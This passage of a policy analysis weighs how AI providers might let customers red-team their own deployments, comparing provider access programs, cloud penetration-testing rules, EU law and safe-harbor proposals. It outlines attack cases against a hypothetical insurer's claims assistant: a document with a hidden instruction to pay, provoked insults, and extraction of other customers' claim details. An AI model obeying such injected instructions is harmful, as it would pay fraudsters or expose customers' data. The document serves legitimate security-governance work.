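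Organizations also take on new liabilities when they join. Under the terms on OpenAI's Japanese application page, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, a false statement in the application is a material breach of contract. The customer must cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims if it uses the access in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.

For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls before it grants access. This program, too, is for scientific work done with the models.

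### Permission to attack a model

A few other arrangements involve jailbreaking, but mostly for the provider's benefit. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* describes OpenAI's network of outside red teamers. OpenAI selects members from applicants and commissions their work, which takes some of them as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate program on safety and misuse.

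Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited experienced red teamers to apply to look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. They would test Anthropic's own safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An employee of the insurer might be accepted into one of these programs and still have no permission to attack the claims assistant.

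The insurer has to ask for an exception to do that. Anthropic's policy doesn't include a process for requesting one. OpenAI may require written terms, and its exceptions apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions, so an insurer that later added a product might have to ask again.

Groq's *Acceptable Use & Responsible AI Policy* (2025) lets customers request exceptions, and it does not rule them out for jailbreak tests of the customer's own application. Customers must tell Groq about their intended uses if Groq asks.

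OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models through one account, has the clearest procedure. It defines red teaming to include tests of applications as well as models, so the insurer's three tests would all count. Customers must get approval before testing. They email a description of the project, the models and providers they want to test, the kinds of attack they plan to use and a timeline. Approval generally takes five business days, and OpenRouter may refuse it. Customers who test without approval risk being banned by the provider or from OpenRouter entirely.

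OpenRouter says it has this rule because most of the models' own terms do not support red teaming. Approval lets it coordinate with the providers and keep the customer's account from being flagged. OpenRouter's approval does not necessarily mean that each provider has waived its ban, so a careful customer would ask it to confirm that the relevant provider has agreed.

| Route | Who may apply | What approval allows | Does it cover jailbreak tests of the applicant's own product? |
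|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Organizations; individuals for the lowest tier | Security work with fewer cyber restrictions | No |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences professionals | Biology research with a Mythos model | No |
| Anthropic, invited bug bounty | Experienced red teamers | Jailbreak tests of Anthropic's safeguards | No |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Organizations and individuals | Defensive security work with more precise safeguards | No |
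| OpenAI, life science access | Select institutions with service agreements | Life science work with a less restricted service | No |
| OpenAI's red team network | Outside experts, whom OpenAI selects | Tests that OpenAI commissions | No |
| OpenAI, case-by-case exceptions | Specific partners | Uses that the policy otherwise prohibits | Possibly, if OpenAI agrees |
| Groq, exception request | Customers with adequate safeguards | More flexibility for business or research | Probably, if Groq agrees |
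| OpenRouter, red-team approval | Customers with a legitimate use case | Adversarial tests of applications and models | Yes |

The programs with the most detailed entry requirements therefore tend not to help a deployer test its own product. A provider can't fairly cite the existence of a verification program as proof that customers have a way to get their jailbreak tests approved.

### Can the provider refuse for any reason?

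Critics of prior approval object that it makes customers depend on the provider's decisions. OpenRouter grants approval at its discretion. OpenAI may end a customer's trusted access at its sole discretion and without a refund. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access to its cyber program at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. A company whose security process relies on such an approval could lose it just before a release.

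UC Today's *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?* extends the worry to the whole economy. If the best defensive tools require verification, companies' ability to withstand attacks starts to depend on a few suppliers' access rules. An insurer that has built on one provider's model already depends on that provider, and would depend on it even more if it needed the provider's permission to test how safe its own product is.

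Providers can reply that they need room for judgment because attackers would learn to satisfy any fixed checklist. They can also reduce the harm from that discretion by explaining how they decide. In an earlier, October 2026 version of its cyber program page, Anthropic listed the main reasons an organization might not qualify, including the nature of its business, difficulty confirming its identity, and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Applicants who are turned down can reapply after seven days, and those who qualify for a lower tier get it while they wait. These protections are sensible, but the program does not cover jailbreaking, and Anthropic's policy gives no comparable criteria for jailbreak tests.

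Fixed requirements can also favor large companies. A large insurer probably already has a security certificate and a named red team. A five-person company that sells a claims assistant to small insurers may have neither, although a successful attack on its product could do just as much harm.

### Can approval keep up with software releases?

Five business days is a full working week. If the insurer updates its assistant every Friday and needs a new approval each time, it will always be testing last week's version. It may also need to test immediately when somebody publishes a new kind of attack.

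Review times vary widely even within one company. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand was delaying Red Team Access decisions. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that one researcher was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and approved three hours later. The newsletter suggests that public work tied to a known organization helped early applicants. One quick approval doesn't show how long a typical applicant will wait, and this one, again, was for security work done with the model.

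The providers' best reply is that a customer shouldn't need a new approval for each release. OpenRouter asks for a timeline and a list of techniques, and its rule doesn't prevent a customer from proposing six months of regular tests. A week's delay at the start of such a program would be a minor nuisance. But the provider would have to approve a continuing program, and none of the exception routes guarantees that. Even with that approval, a list of approved techniques might not include next month's new attack, so the customer would want permission for broad kinds of attack.

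### Should a vendor choose its own examiners?

A company that decides who may attack its models can choose friendly testers or keep testers away from embarrassing topics. OpenAI selects the members of its red-team network and decides what they work on. The public is also worse off if other people hold back from testing. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties, told CyberScoop that reluctance to test AI systems "creates some risk" for everyone, because companies are deploying them faster than governance can keep up.

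Secrecy may also make defenses worse over time. When OpenAI released some safety classifiers for anyone to inspect, Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Fortune (2025) that sharing how defenses work can cause short-term pain but produces robust defenses in the long term. He was talking about releasing software, but his reasoning also applies to some extent to letting people attack a live service, because a provider can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about.

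Providers can answer that they do let outsiders test their systems. Before it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned two outside organizations to test its cybersecurity safeguards, and the company Gray Swan also ran automated tests. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. In its disclosure policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic also supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. A provider can add that it has a strong commercial interest in finding flaws before criminals do, and that vetted testers are less likely to leak a dangerous technique.

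This argument is a fairly good defense of how providers test their own models, but it is much weaker for deployers. However carefully Anthropic chooses its testers, none of them is likely to email a doctored claim form to one insurer's assistant to see whether it pays the claim. The insurer's own team is the obvious choice to run that test, but under a ban with prior approval it has to wait for an answer from the provider, which may have no procedure for such a request.

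## The case for letting customers test their own deployments without asking

Some people would let customers attack whatever they deploy without asking the provider first. They argue that a company can't sensibly answer for a system without knowing how it fails, and providers' contracts make the insurer answer for everything its claims assistant does. Cloud companies once had a similar disagreement with their customers about ordinary security tests, and both AWS and Microsoft eventually stopped requiring approval for many of them.

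### How cloud companies stopped requiring approval

Microsoft used to require customers to fill in a form and give at least seven days' notice before running a penetration test on servers they rented from Azure, its cloud service. *Tip of the Day*, an undated Microsoft post from when the service was called Windows Azure, explains that testing "can be indistinguishable from a real attack". The same reasoning supports today's bans on jailbreaking.

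Microsoft dropped the requirement for Azure on 15 June 2017. Tests still looked like attacks, and Azure's automated abuse detection occasionally flags legitimate ones, but Microsoft now deals with this afterwards. According to Microsoft's guide to penetration testing on Azure, a customer that receives an abuse notice should reply with its authorization and a description of what it was testing. The authorization comes from the owner of the resources, who must give it in writing to an outside testing firm. Microsoft does not grant permission on the customer's behalf.

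AWS made a similar change in 2019. Under the policy AWS had published by March of that year, customers could test their own resources on eight services without approval, including virtual servers, managed databases and the Lambda service, which runs customers' code on demand. AWS asked them to limit scans to one gigabit or 10,000 requests per second, and banned all flooding attacks. Customers had to pay for any damage to AWS or its other customers. They also had to report flaws in AWS's own tools or services within 24 hours of finishing a test.

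AWS kept its infrastructure and "the AWS services themselves" off limits. It still wanted advance requests for larger exercises, such as war games and tests with red and blue teams. Staff reviewed each request by hand, and a reply could take up to seven days. The change therefore let customers test without asking only what they had built on AWS, and only with more routine attacks.

The change made a large difference to at least one AWS customer, Auth0, which handles logins for other firms' applications. Auth0's *AWS Increases Security Scan Freedom* describes how the company had scanned its AWS systems, spread across more than 120 accounts, from outside only monthly or quarterly. Each round of scans needed approval and had to fit into an allotted period. George Vauter, a security engineer there, wrote that this process left security teams playing "catch-up" at companies that released code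 often. After the change, Auth0 built a tool that scanned continuously. In a week it collected over 3,800 public internet addresses that the company's AWS resources were using.

This is one satisfied customer's account, and Vauter does not say how many flaws the extra scans found. But Auth0 tested less often when it had to ask, which supports the complaint that an insurer with weekly releases would make about having to ask for approval.

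AWS still limits what a customer can permit. *Vulnerability Reporting* allows tests on listed services without prior approval, but a customer can permit them only on its own accounts and resources. AWS cannot authorize research on third parties' infrastructure, and its ban on circumventing a model's safety filters still applies. An insurer on AWS can attack its own virtual server without telling anyone, but it can't jailbreak the model that the server calls.

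### Microsoft's permission to attack AI systems

Microsoft's undated *Security Testing Rules of Engagement* cover all the products and services it owns or manages, including AI services, and apply to customers as well as outside researchers. They encourage attempts to "break out of AI system boundaries", for example by bypassing restrictions in the system prompt, and tests of AI models' robustness "by attempting to bypass restrictions or prompts". Testers must stay within their own tenant (the separate area of Microsoft's cloud that holds one customer's accounts and data) or other assets they have explicit authorization to test.

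If the insurer had built its assistant on one of Microsoft's own AI services, all three of its tests would probably qualify, and it would not have to request approval for any of them. A tester who tries to get another customer's claim details, or who submits a document with a hidden instruction to pay, is trying to bypass the system prompt. The insults go against the model's training, and the entry on robustness seems broad enough to cover them.

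It would have to follow some awkward rules, however. Testers must immediately report any vulnerability they find in Microsoft's online services, and they may not exploit it beyond an initial proof of concept. With ordinary software, it is usually clear whose code contains the flaw, but if the claims assistant fails to follow its instructions on one attempt in fifty, the fault could lie in Microsoft's model or in the insurer's prompt. A red team would normally repeat the attack to measure how often it works, and do so again after every fix. If the flaw counts as Microsoft's, that repetition might go beyond a proof of concept.

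The rules also forbid testers from running more code or extracting secrets after a successful break-in. Microsoft's own red team did something similar when it combined prompt injections with a script. A customer could probably run such a test on its own application, because Microsoft's Azure guide describes the ban as applying to actions against Microsoft's services. But if an attack passes through both the application and Microsoft's services, the tester has to judge when to stop.

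The limit on volume is vague too. Microsoft prohibits automated testing that generates "excessive traffic" but doesn't define the limit, whereas AWS's 2019 policy gave customers a number. Microsoft may interrupt even a valid test at its discretion, and it may suspend customers who break the rules or the terms of the service. The insurer would have permission to test, but no assurance that its account would keep working during a test.

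A customer also needs permission for what the model writes during a test. Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* (version 2.0, 1 April 2025) prohibits hate speech, harassment and many other kinds of content. It also requires customers to ensure that their applications are "tested thoroughly, continuously". A customer that tried to provoke hate speech to find and fix the weakness could therefore break the content rules while following the testing requirement.

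Microsoft solves this with a "Limited exception" that lets customers produce otherwise prohibited content to evaluate and improve safety systems and applications for their own use. They may also do so to test Microsoft's generative AI services, as far as the rules of engagement allow, and to fine-tune models that prevent such content. They may use any harmful results only for internal evaluation and reporting, and they remain responsible for obeying the law on keeping, destroying or reporting them. AWS also requires some customers to test, but its ban on circumventing filters has no matching exception.

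Microsoft's permission is less useful to customers who choose another company's model. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), the code of conduct has applied since 1 June 2026 even to models in its catalog that Microsoft does not itself sell. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an analysis by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, notes that these models also remain subject to their own license terms. If the model developer's license bans jailbreaking, Microsoft's encouragement doesn't remove the ban.

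Permission to test is also uncertain for outside models that Microsoft does sell, such as Grok and Mistral's models. SAMexpert reports that in June Microsoft moved the developers' individual terms from its main contract terms to a documentation page, which it can change without announcing it in its monthly log. An insurer that relied on standing permission would have to keep checking that page.

### What the copyright commitment requires

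Microsoft makes one kind of testing a condition of legal protection. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, it defends customers against certain intellectual property claims over what its models produce. *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* says that customers who can configure the system prompt qualify only if they have evaluated their product with tests designed to detect third-party content. Microsoft suggests guided red teaming and systematic measurement as methods. Customers must address any significant, continuing reproduction of other people's work that the tests reveal, keep a report of the results, and provide it if there is a claim.

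This condition, in effect since 1 December 2023, is weaker support for standing permission than it first appears. It concerns copied text and images, so it would not require the insurer to check whether strangers can trick the assistant into paying them. A customer could satisfy it by measuring ordinary outputs, without attempting any jailbreaks. Microsoft also states that customers have "no obligation to conduct direct testing of Microsoft services".

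For open-ended text generation on Azure OpenAI, customers must also keep a jailbreak filter on to retain the protection. That would suit the insurer's red team, which wants the normal safeguards on anyway. The conditions change from time to time, and customers normally get six months to meet new requirements. SAMexpert dates the latest revision it found to 20 March 2026.

Microsoft's documents show that a large provider can give customers standing permission and write the rest of its terms to fit. A more cautious provider would most want to know how often attackers have tried to pass off their attacks as permitted testing, and the documents don't include that information.

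### Do any laws require adversarial tests?

The laws that come closest to requiring deployers to attack their own systems either apply to relatively few systems or do not require attacks. If the law did require deployers to run such tests, standing permission would be easier to defend, because a provider that banned them would be asking its customers to break the law.

The EU AI Act's main robustness requirements cover high-risk systems and do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the areas Annex III covers. The annex's insurance entry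 covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so an assistant that only pays small claims may well fall outside it.

Suppose the insurer did build a high-risk system, perhaps one that helped to price health insurance. The Act places the duties mainly on the system's "provider", a word it uses differently from the AI industry. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* quotes the Act's definition, which includes anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The insurer would therefore be the provider, and the company that made the model would be its supplier.

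A firm that only deploys someone else's system has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The summary in *Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, does not list a duty to test. But under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

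The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, in a version from before the Act's July 2026 amendments, requires providers of high-risk systems to make them resilient against attempts by unauthorized outsiders to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, technical measures must also address inputs designed to make the model err. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 9* requires providers to test these systems before releasing them. Neither article requires providers to attack their own systems.

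A company could try to meet the requirement with other evidence. As *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, machine learning researchers study robustness against both adversarial and non-adversarial causes of unwanted outputs. A company could use misspelled claim forms and blurry photographs to test for non-adversarial causes. But it is hard to see how it could show that its system resists attackers if nobody had ever attacked it. In practice, the Act comes close to requiring adversarial tests of high-risk systems. Article 55 explicitly requires adversarial testing, but only by the makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

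Technical standards should eventually clarify which tests are enough. The European Parliament's research service reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and that it deals with quality management.

### Is a supplier's ban an excuse?

If the insurer's system is high-risk, the insurer cannot defend a failure to comply with the AI Act by pointing to its supplier's terms. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI model for it. The agreement must specify the technical access and other help that the provider needs to "fully comply" with the Act. An insurer that can't get such an agreement should probably look for another supplier.

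The amended article is more specific about companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must tell them about the system's known limitations and failure modes and give them "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The paragraph on supply agreements does not contain this exemption.

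This gives the insurer a good argument in a negotiation, but it doesn't entitle the insurer to ignore the ban. Article 25 requires the parties to agree on access but does not state that a customer may jailbreak the supplier's live service. A supplier could offer a separate test environment or limit the kinds of attack it allows. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Act, may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the office is also preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

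The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025, is more demanding. Firms that supervisors select must undergo a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. In this test, a red team imitates real attackers' methods against live systems that support the firm's critical or important functions. Other firms must also test their systems, but penetration testing is only one of several methods they can use.

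DORA therefore requires some firms to commission attacks on themselves. It does not mention jailbreaks or prompt injection, and an assistant that issues only small payments may not support a critical function. But if the assistant is within the scope of such a test, the supplier's ban does not excuse the firm from testing it. The firm must ensure that the supplier takes part, and it remains fully responsible for complying with the law. Contracts for services that support critical or important functions must also require suppliers to cooperate with threat-led tests. An insurer that had accepted a standard ban on jailbreaking for such a service would need to change its contract before the test began.

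As enacted, Colorado's 2024 law on AI and discrimination (Senate Bill 24-205) gives companies a defense if they discover and correct a violation through adversarial testing or red teaming, user feedback or an internal review, and otherwise comply with a recognized framework for managing AI risks. It doesn't require red teaming. A supplier's ban wouldn't excuse discrimination, but it could deprive the deployer of one way to qualify for the defense. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, so a company should check that the current version still contains the defense.

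Most deployers, including an insurer with a small claims assistant, therefore can't argue that the law requires them to jailbreak their products. They have to argue instead that they are responsible for what those products do. If the assistant pays a fraudster, the insurer loses the money, whatever the supplier's terms prohibited.

### What if a jailbreak works on every customer?

The cloud precedent is imperfect because customers are harder to separate on a shared model than on rented servers. AWS can separate one customer's server from another's, so a tester who breaks into the insurer's server mostly learns about that server. But many companies send their requests to the same model, so a prompt that overcomes its safety training in the insurer's assistant might also work in a bank's. The insurer can consent only to attacks on its own product.

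AWS's old policy supports this objection, because it let customers attack what they had built but not the services underneath. By the same logic, the insurer could test its payment limits and its search tool's permissions, but not the model. AWS is stricter about Connect Customer, a service for running contact centers. *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* bars customers from running security or penetration tests because of the "inherent risk of damage". AWS does its own testing and refers customers with security requirements to their account team. A provider could reasonably argue that its model is more like Connect than like a rented server.

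The comparison with contact center testing is only partly convincing. A careless test of a contact center might interrupt other companies' calls, whereas a single jailbreak prompt puts little more load on a model than a question about a claim form. The danger with a jailbreak is that the tester learns a technique that then spreads. Rate limits can control heavy traffic, but they won't stop a tester from posting a successful prompt online.

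Microsoft's rules encourage customers to test some shared systems by trying to break out of the containers that separate customers' programs in Azure Websites and Azure Functions. A hole in that barrier could put other customers at risk, so this is closer to jailbreaking than testing one's own server is. Microsoft asks testers to stop as soon as they succeed and to report the flaw privately so that the company can fix it before anyone publishes it, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

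Similar conditions could work for jailbreaks. The weakness exists whether or not the insurer looks for it, and a criminal who finds it won't ask for permission or report it. Honest testers might at least tell the provider. But a jailbreak may be harder to fix than a faulty container, since the provider may have to retrain the model or add a filter that also blocks some harmless requests. Until it is fixed, anyone who knows the technique could leak it. If thousands of deployers test freely, many more people will know such techniques than if the provider picks a few dozen testers. Advocates of standing permission should accept that it increases the risk of leaks.

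The danger to other customers depends on how often an attack on one product works on another. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that applications that share a model can have quite different weaknesses, so a trick that works on the claims assistant may depend on the insurer's own system prompt or on how the assistant reads emailed documents. Such a trick poses less danger to other customers, and the provider's own testers would probably miss it. The universal jailbreaks that Anthropic seeks through its bug bounty pose more danger because they are more likely to work in many products.

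The objection is therefore stronger against some tests than others. When the insurer emails a document with a hidden instruction to pay, it mainly learns whether its own payment limits hold, and it can often fix a failure by changing what the assistant is allowed to do. The insult test attacks training that every customer relies on, but the worst likely result is some rude text. Neither test is much like trying to extract instructions for a biological weapon, which the insurer has no business reason to do.

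A sensible permission would probably exclude that last kind of test and require customers to report any technique that seems likely to work beyond their own product. Microsoft's exception is broader. It treats insults and terrorist propaganda alike, for example, though customers may use the results only in limited ways and must still obey the law.

DORA also allows pooled tests of a shared supplier. If a threat-led test could harm the supplier's customers outside the financial sector, the firm and the supplier can agree that the supplier will hire an outside tester and that several financial firms will take part under the direction of one of them. Insurers that use the same model could test its shared safeguards together this way, while each continued to attack its own assistant's tools and payment limits.

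## The case for a safe harbor for good-faith testing

Under a safe harbor, a provider keeps its general ban on jailbreaking but promises not to punish people for testing in good faith. The idea comes from computer security, where many companies promise not to sue hackers who look for flaws and report them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) proposed extending it to AI models, and much of the later debate refers to that paper.

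### Two promises and the duties that go with them

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney). They checked whether each company gave researchers special access, promised not to sue them, and explained its account suspensions or heard appeals against them. None of the seven fully protected research on how models behave. Anthropic and Meta protected only conventional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts, and both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

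They asked developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, the company would not sue good-faith researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law on unauthorized computer access, or under the part of US copyright law that forbids breaking technical locks. It would also waive any terms of its own that prohibited the research. However, a company can't rule out prosecution, and in some places generating certain images is a crime, even for a test.

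Researchers can lose their accounts even if nobody sues them, and some already had. The proposal therefore also includes a technical safe harbor, under which the company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts for good-faith research. The company would hear appeals, restore accounts it had wrongly suspended, and not limit research just because the results might hurt its interests.

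In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had opened to them and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop testing, report it and delete any copies.

The legal promise depends on what testers do rather than who they are, and a court can check their conduct afterwards. Testers therefore don't have to wait for the provider's approval, which a ban with prior authorization would require.

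### Letting outsiders vet the testers

Protecting accounts is harder, because a provider has to decide quickly whether a stream of hostile messages is research. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities, government bodies or nonprofits choose who gets access. Each organization would have its own API keys, so the provider could trace misuse to that organization and hold it responsible. Meta had already given researchers access to social media data through the University of Michigan. Longpre and colleagues admit that this approach would work badly if companies picked only a few partners or left out their critics.

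Alternatively, researchers could register their projects in advance, giving their names, API key, timeline and the forbidden topics they planned to test. If the provider's systems flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if there was none. For a registered project, they would check that the account belonged to a recognized academic or research institution, that the violations matched the plan, and that the researcher had followed the disclosure rules. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a time limit of perhaps 30 days.

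A registered schedule would help the provider tell the insurer's tests from a fraudster's messages. But the insurer would fail the first check because it is not a research institution. The insurer also couldn't wait 30 days for an appeal, because its customers would have no claims assistant in the meantime.

### What the developers did next

The paper came out alongside an open letter that over 350 researchers and advocates signed. Three months later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that some companies supported the idea but many legal teams were reluctant. Several companies had indicated that they wouldn't change their policies until the government required them to.

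After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors found the scope ambiguous. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, some of them named Cohere as the other partial exception. At the time, Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if testers reported the results, but it made no explicit legal promise. The research exception in Cohere's November 2024 policy seems narrower.

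Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025), a brief by six of the original authors, repeated that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Anthropic had recently started to accept reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned that companies' safe harbors may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from their ordinary security channels.

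These developers have therefore done more to receive jailbreak reports than to protect the people who look for jailbreaks. Microsoft, which was not among the seven, goes further by giving standing permission to attack its AI services.

### HackerOne's standard text

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text its customers can adopt. It complements a similar text from 2022 for conventional security research. HackerOne's Ilona Cohen told CyberScoop that the US Justice Department's policy of not charging good-faith security researchers "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

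HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers good-faith testing for any "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in an AI system. Including unintended outcomes is important because an assistant that insults customers may have no security flaw in the usual sense. Testers must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn primarily to make the system or its users safer. They may lose the protection if they withhold findings until the company pays, take sensitive data, or copy the system to build a competing product.

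One of the three commitments a company makes by adopting the text is to exempt good-faith research "on a limited basis" from any terms of service or usage policy that would interfere with it. This is better for testers than just a promise not to sue, because a jailbreak within the exemption doesn't break the company's rules.

It also promises not to take legal action against researchers or report them, even if they bypass technical protections.

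Finally, if a third party sues the researcher, and the researcher asks for help, the company will take steps to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. The company need only share information it has. HackerOne's announcement describes this as "supporting researchers", but the company doesn't agree to pay for a lawyer or cover damages.

The text is essentially a legal safe harbor and doesn't mention accounts. A company that has waived its ban would find it hard to justify suspending someone for breaking it, but its automated systems might suspend them anyway, and the text provides no appeal or deadline for restoring access.

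The safe harbor also applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls, and only to research reported to the company while its program is active. The company states that it can't authorize research on third-party AI systems and that third parties "are not bound by this safe harbor statement".

### The insurer invites hackers

Suppose the insurer adopts HackerOne's text and offers rewards to anyone who can break its claims assistant. One hacker submits a claim form with a hidden instruction to pay. Another gets the assistant to insult people. The insurer welcomes both findings and has promised not to sue either hacker.

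But the insurer controls only part of what they attacked. It wrote the system prompt, set the payment limits and can switch the assistant off, but it doesn't control the model's training or the provider's filters. The model most naturally counts as a third-party AI system, which the insurer can't authorize anyone to test. Nearly every attack on the assistant sends input to the model.

If the assistant runs on Claude, the hacker who provoked the insults at the insurer's invitation has probably broken Anthropic's usage policy. The 1 May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement prohibits customers from letting their end users bypass safety measures. A public invitation to jailbreak an assistant built on OpenAI's models might therefore breach the agreement even if nobody accepts it.

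The provider could take legal action against the hackers, but it has little reason to pursue someone who made an insurer's chatbot rude. The insurer faces a greater risk, because the provider could suspend its account.

The insurer could tell hackers not to attempt jailbreaks, but this would leave out many of the attacks criminals will try. It could also run the program on a separate account, which would make the test traffic easier to identify but wouldn't authorize the testing. The insurer can invite jailbreaks safely only if the provider agrees.

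HackerOne's text does not help the insurer's own security team, because nobody expected the insurer to sue its staff. The team, too, needs a promise from the provider.

### A promise the provider could make

The simplest solution would be for the provider to adopt HackerOne's text, which would lift the provider's ban on jailbreaking for good-faith tests of the model. But the insurer would still have no assurance about its account. To be protected, the insurer would also have to report its research to the provider, and a team that runs thousands of attacks before each release would need to know which results to send.

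A promise written for deployers could deal with both problems. In plain words, it might read:

> You may attack any product you have built on our models, and so may your employees, your contractors and the researchers you invite. Our bans on bypassing safeguards and on safety testing don't apply to these attacks if you write a test plan before you start, use invented customers and your own money, and don't try to get help with weapons or other serious crimes. If you find a technique that probably works beyond your product, you must also tell us privately and give us time to fix it. We won't sue you or your testers, or suspend your account, over attacks that follow these rules. Our filters will stay on, and we may slow your traffic if it threatens our service. If we suspend you by mistake, we will restore your access within one business day of receiving your test plan. You remain responsible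 for any harm your tests do to others. If we disagree about whether you followed these rules, an independent reviewer will decide.

The first sentence is the only one the insurer can't supply itself. It lets the insurer extend the provider's permission to the hackers it invites.

An insurer that uses Claude through Bedrock would need this promise from both Anthropic and AWS.

### Who pays if a test causes harm?

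Some of these rules resemble the conditions in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI developers. The paper calls for safe harbors that protect good-faith testing under published rules of engagement from both lawsuits and account suspensions. Testers would have to disclose flaws responsibly, avoid misusing sensitive information and comply with other laws. They would not get blanket immunity, and in a dispute they would have to show that they had met the conditions.

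Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about liability than the 2024 proposal, and call for carefully limited protection for auditors. An auditor usually has far less money than the company it audits and may turn down the riskiest work for fear of a lawsuit. But if the law protects auditors too broadly, there may be harms for which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable.

The paper doesn't directly address companies that build on other developers' models, but the gap in liability seems easier to avoid in their case. A hacker's test might make the claims assistant reveal a real customer's medical records. The insurer can reasonably stay responsible to that customer, even if the provider has promised not to punish the test, because the insurer chose to invite hackers and to test on real data.

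As the paper points out, developers don't have to wait for a law to publish explicit permission to test and promise not to retaliate.

### Safe harbors in the EU code and US bills

The EU has something close to a safe harbor in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The code was released on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign up agree to give independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models and not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" over the evaluators' tests or published findings. That phrase seems to rule out both lawsuits and account suspensions.

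The evaluators have to meet five conditions. They must not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, misuse users' data, seriously endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

This promise protects accounts more strongly than HackerOne's, but few people will benefit from it. The chapter covers only models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, and its drafters expected about 5 to 15 companies to fall under those rules. Each company chooses its own evaluators but must publish its criteria. The evaluators study large-scale risks from the model, sometimes using a version with few safeguards. An insurer testing whether its assistant will pay a false claim is doing different work and wouldn't normally qualify.

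In 2024, Klyman and colleagues asked the US Congress to add generative AI to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill with a safe harbor for research on social media. They also drafted wording to extend the Defense Department's AI bug bounties from security flaws to unsafe model behavior. To protect researchers from copyright claims, they supported an exemption from the ban on breaking technical locks, but noted that researchers could still face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

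Several later bills would protect developers. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes California's SB 813, which would give companies some protection from liability if an independent organization certified them. It stalled in 2025, and its backers planned a revised version for 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention SB 3444, which would limit developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI testified for it in April 2026 and withdrew its support after a public backlash. People sometimes call such provisions safe harbors too, but they wouldn't stop a provider from suspending a customer that jailbreaks its own product.

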